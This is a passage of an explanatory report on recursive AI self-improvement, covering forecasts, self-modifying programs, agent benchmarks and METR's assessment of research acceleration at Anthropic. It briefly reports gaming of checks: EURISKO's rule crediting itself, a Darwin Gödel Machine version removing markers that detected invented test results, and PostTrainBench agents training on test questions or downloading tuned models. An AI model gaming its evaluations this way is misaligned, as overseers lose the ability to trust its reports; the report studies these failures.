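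Some limits would remain however much computing power an AI had. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, could still lose a game from a hopeless position, and couldn't predict the weather far ahead. It might also lack data about skills that people have never written down. Ord thinks discussions of intelligence explosions too often assume that an explosion would end close to perfect rationality. It could stop well short of that, and explosions starting from different systems could stop at different levels.

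### How likely, and how soon?

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made one of the few estimates of both speed and size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model depends on how much full automation speeds up research at first, on the returns to research effort, and on how far software is from its limits. They thought there was about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that the improvements would compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means overall progress at the recent rate, including the part that came from additional chips. The estimates rest on best guesses about inputs that nobody has measured well, and they apply only if AI takes over all of the research.

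In a 2025 pilot forecasting study by METR, experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, gave 8%. Both groups answered before the rapid automation of 2026, so they might give higher figures now.

Jack Clark's 2026 forecast is about a different event, although it sounds much bolder. He put the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. He could be right even if progress doesn't accelerate at all, because an AI could train its successor without human help but take the usual three months and achieve no more than the usual improvement.

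METR's measurements showed that the length of task AI can complete had been doubling about every three months, and in September 2026 Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolated that trend. If AI could then complete tasks that take an expert eight hours, seven doublings would bring the length to 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work, by June 2028. Chan and colleagues concluded that AI could be doing months-long research projects by mid-2028, and that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

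The extrapolation assumes that the trend continues and that METR's tasks resemble real research. Ord also worries that this measure could go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. It is somewhat like the average time a machine runs between failures. If an AI's success rate on each step rises only from 99% to 99.99%, it makes one mistake in every 10,000 steps instead of one in every 100, so it can work a hundred times longer between mistakes. An AI that never made a mistake on the kinds of task in the test could work on them forever, but it might still be slow to learn or poor at coming up with new ideas, and those abilities could matter more for building a better successor.

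## What have self-improving systems and AI laboratories achieved so far?

Programs have been changing their own rules since around 1980, but they made limited gains and then stopped improving. Progress has been much faster at leading laboratories, which now use AI throughout their research, though people still run the process.

### Programs that modify themselves

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat described the best-known early self-improving program in *EURISKO* (1983). The program stored its heuristics, rules of thumb such as "look at extreme cases", in the same form as the rest of its knowledge, so it could apply them to each other to alter some and invent new ones. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which was supposed to rise when the heuristic led to something useful.

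Lenat entered EURISKO's designs in a national tournament for a science-fiction war game in which players build a fleet on a fixed budget. The program fought simulated battles overnight, and Lenat sorted through the results in the morning. The designs won in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for winning and EURISKO 40%. The system that scored EURISKO's own rules was easy to fool, and one rule earned a very high score by adding its name to the credits of rules that had done well. EURISKO never became able to continue without Lenat, who moved on to building an enormous database of common-sense knowledge.

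AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses the company's Gemini language models to propose changes to a program. It runs each new version, scores it automatically and builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a 23% faster version of a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini, and this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this was a feedback loop, though a weak one. A 1% saving would shorten a three-month training run by less than a day. DeepMind's researchers called the gains moderate and noted that each cycle took months. People also chose the problems and wrote the programs that scored the answers.

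The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), came closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI. It was a coding agent that edited its own Python code and replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine with tests. The system kept an archive of working versions, picked one, had it propose and write a change to itself, and tested the result on programming tasks. After 80 rounds, its score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software. Its changes included better tools for editing files and a step that wrote several solutions and compared them. Some of these gains carried over when the researchers swapped in a different language model, so they did not all depend on the quirks of the original one.

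The agent could not change the language model it ran on or the procedure that chose which versions to keep. In one experiment, the researchers asked it to stop inventing results for tests it had never run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect invented results. Newer language models have since come close to full marks on SWE-bench, so better models eventually raised the score more than the agent's changes to the software around the model.

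*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can change weights too. Each agent gets a small language model that has had only its first phase of training, and has one chip and ten hours to improve the model's score on a given test. In early 2026 results, the best agent's models averaged 23%, while the developers' own tuned versions averaged 51%. However, an agent beat the developers by 89% to 67% on a test of how well a model calls other software. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a model someone else had tuned.

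The developers had far more time and computing power, so the comparison is weak evidence of what an agent could do with a laboratory's resources. The agents were also training models much weaker than themselves. To improve itself in this way, an agent would need access to its own weights and enough chips to retrain them.

### Why agents run out of easy gains

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. It suits a study of AI research because contributors have long been improving the training code, and one of their inventions, a rule for adjusting weights called Muon, is now widely used. In April, METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents.

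In July, METR (2026) proposed using the contest to measure an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than the agent. It estimated that each 1% improvement takes $2,500 of human labour, based largely on interviews with two prolific contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work. METR then gave agents a record from March 2026, with a training time of 85.56 seconds, and let each spend more than $10,000 trying to beat it.

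The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At METR's rate for human labour, a $3,000 horizon corresponds to an improvement of only 1.2%, or about one second of training time. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation in training times, and they vanished when METR retested the code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real gains, though METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

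Even if an agent can do better than a person with $1,000, a laboratory that runs it twice may not get twice the gain. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR explain this with an "apple-picking" model, in which possible improvements are like apples at different heights and an agent can reach only the lower ones. It picks those quickly and cheaply but then has nothing left to pick, while people continue to find apples all over the tree.

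Suppose people find a 1% improvement for every $2,500 they spend. An agent finds its first 1% for $200, but it can find only 4% in total. With $1,000 to spend, the agent is far ahead. At $10,000 the two are level, so $10,000 is the agent's expenditure horizon. At $50,000 people have gained about 20% and the agent still has 4%. A second copy of the agent would add nothing, because it would find only the improvements the first had already found.

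The model predicts that earlier human work shouldn't change how an agent compares with people, since people find both easy and hard improvements and leave the mix much as it was. Earlier work by agents should matter a great deal, because it uses up the easy improvements. The model also implies that if the millions of AI copies expected by proponents of an intelligence explosion can all find only the same improvements, most of them will have nothing to do. Self-improvement can then continue only if each generation of AI can find improvements that the last one couldn't.

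There is some evidence that newer models can. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest, limited to the rule for adjusting weights. The company, which builds tools for training AI, scored each model by how much of a set gap it closed:

| Model | Share of the gap closed | Length of its best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 3.0 days |
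| Claude Opus 5 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 82% | 8.7 days |

Fable 5 had closed only about 41% of the gap after the first day, so half of its progress came later. METR, by contrast, saw an early plateau, although the contests differ and Prime Intellect's runs were much longer. In Prime Intellect's previous experiments, agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they concentrated on other people's proposals. This time the company withheld those proposals from the agents. However, Prime Intellect doubts that methods from such a contest would necessarily work in large training runs, and the agents' gains can speed up AI progress only if they do.

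METR's study also has limits. It measured agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone. Its software was wasteful, with experiments accounting for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, though METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would have raised the maximum gain. The models' developers may also have trained them on the contest, which would make the results a poor guide to performance on problems outside the training data.

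### What Anthropic reports

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

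Even eight times as much code of the same quality would not make research eight times faster. If an engineer spent half their time writing code and that half became eight times faster, the whole job would go only about 1.8 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR still thinks it plausible, given the eightfold rise, that Anthropic's researchers have become more than twice as productive.

In a March 2026 poll, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was a fourfold speed-up, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, considers a true fourfold gain very unlikely and asks what exactly the question was and how long people spent on it.

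The company's tests of particular skills are easier to interpret. In one, each new model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The gains on NanoGPT were only about a second, but contributors had already spent years removing the waste from its code. Anthropic's test probably starts with most of the easy improvements still available, which are the low apples in the apple-picking model.

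In another experiment, AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

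Anthropic also tested research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The models had an advantage because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly, so the rise from one model to the next is better evidence than either score.

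The most direct measure of Claude's role is how much research it leads. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Some accounts start from under 1% in February, which is consistent with this. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. Claude's share of the progress would also be smaller than its share of the work if people kept the hardest and most important projects for themselves.

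### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June they had worked less than the human staff. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000. These figures show how much researchers rely on agents, but they don't measure how much of the agents' work is useful.

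OpenAI's data on success and supervision are more informative. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January at most levels of difficulty, but people still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a great deal.

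A rule that restricts one model may redirect research more than it reduces it. On 7 August, OpenAI moved its Astra model to more secure systems because of its possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but staff allocated more to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

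Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

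METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two years. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

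Faster progress could have had other causes. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR said it could confidently rule out growth in training compute as a cause. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

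The 80% refers to the acceleration, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If progress is now twice as fast, the extra speed is equal to the whole of the old speed, and AI accounts for 0.8 of that. Without AI's contribution, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI speeds it up by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation for METR's other figures gives a wide range:

| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with before | Part due to AI, if AI explains 80% of the rise |
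|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| Lower figure that would not surprise METR | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| Higher figure that would not surprise METR | 3 times | 2.1 times |
| Index scores, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Index scores, all developers' models | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |

The last row is lower partly because including other developers' models in the index changes Anthropic's estimated trend. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

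Outsiders can't settle this from public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says that someone who saw only the released models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, without a lasting change of pace. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out that conclusion. METR had those scores, and this is an important reason to take its estimate seriously.

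Readers can't check most of the rest, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. The company said it was protecting details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions and say which relied on redacted material. It added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff disagreed somewhat about the results.

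METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Whitfill and Wu's data supported conflicting answers on whether a bottleneck would do so, and Anthropic redacted the analysis that might have helped to resolve the question.

METR also compared Anthropic's private data with its public statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a speed-up from AI that was significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below twofold, and it allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic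 risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A doubled pace doesn't show that acceleration has become self-sustaining. In September, Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that research productivity rose about 9% per point of capability, below the 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. METR's result makes it more likely that this figure is rising, since a large part of the speed-up seems to have come within a year. But one year's average doesn't show whether the pace would keep increasing if Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips.

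### How reliable are reports of a speed-up?

People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

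If Anthropic's staff misjudged their speed in the same proportion, their reported fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether they did, and the trial is too old to show how AI affects developers now. Its participants were working on large projects they already knew expertly, and they used tools from early 2025, before agents could work alone for hours.

METR tried to repeat the trial later in 2025 and included the results in its February progress report (METR, 2026). Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect. By then, many developers withheld tasks they were unwilling to do without AI, so the trial probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. In a later METR survey, respondents reported roughly twofold gains, which METR advised readers to treat with great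 caution.

Surveys can also mislead in the opposite direction. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but mostly because of other evidence.

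Anthropic has a commercial interest in how investors see its progress. Tom's Hardware notes that the company's figures on code are unaudited and appeared days after it filed to go public. METR's assessment came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Appearing to make rapid progress could raise the share price, but Anthropic also has a reason to understate acceleration, because it has promised safeguards above a certain level. METR thought the August report did understate the acceleration, which is at least some evidence that Anthropic is not simply exaggerating.

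Most of the measurements come from tasks that a computer can check. METR warned that the doubling might not apply to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Epoch AI likewise found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. Laboratories also use automatic checks to train their models, so rapid progress on these tasks may be weaker evidence of progress in judgement, taste and long-term planning.

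Later in November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of task that models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached task lengths of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

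Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which weakens the suspicion that progress is confined to tasks computers can check. But Kinniment and colleagues note in their title that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". A task that takes an expert 27 hours is expensive to create and test on people, and one that takes several months would cost far more. Researchers may therefore have the least evidence about AI's abilities when those abilities matter most for full automation.

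### Is there a "self" that improves?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer and researcher Salvaggio (2026) asks what "self" means in "self-improvement". In today's systems, many copies of a model with the same training work on tasks that somebody has set, and a test is used to select which results to keep. These systems need a signal for what counts as better, and that signal has to be changed when it stops being useful. Salvaggio argues that a model can't yet produce and change this signal well enough for itself.

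He expects the copies in a closed loop to converge on the same few ideas. As evidence, he describes a 2026 study that gave agents research questions from unpublished conference submissions. The agents had to design and run their own experiments, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could handle the engineering but did very badly at the research. They persisted with approaches that had plainly failed and made poor use of feedback.

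The objection doesn't count against RSI in the broad sense, which requires only that AI help to build a better successor. A laboratory can speed up its progress without any single thing that improves itself, just as a company can become more productive by replacing its staff. A poor result from current agents also doesn't show what later ones will do. Salvaggio's argument is much stronger against the idea that the process has already become independent of people. In all the systems described above, people supplied the measure of success, and when the measure was faulty, the program sometimes exploited it. EURISKO's self-crediting rule and the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers are similar examples of this failure, more than thirty years apart.

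The Darwin Gödel Machine probably came closest to an AI that improves itself unaided. It repeatedly wrote and tested changes to its own code, but its language model stayed fixed and people had chosen the benchmark. Laboratories get much larger gains by replacing the model, but people still decide what to research, which results to trust and when to begin an expensive training run. In METR's understanding, AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's researchers nevertheless described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon.
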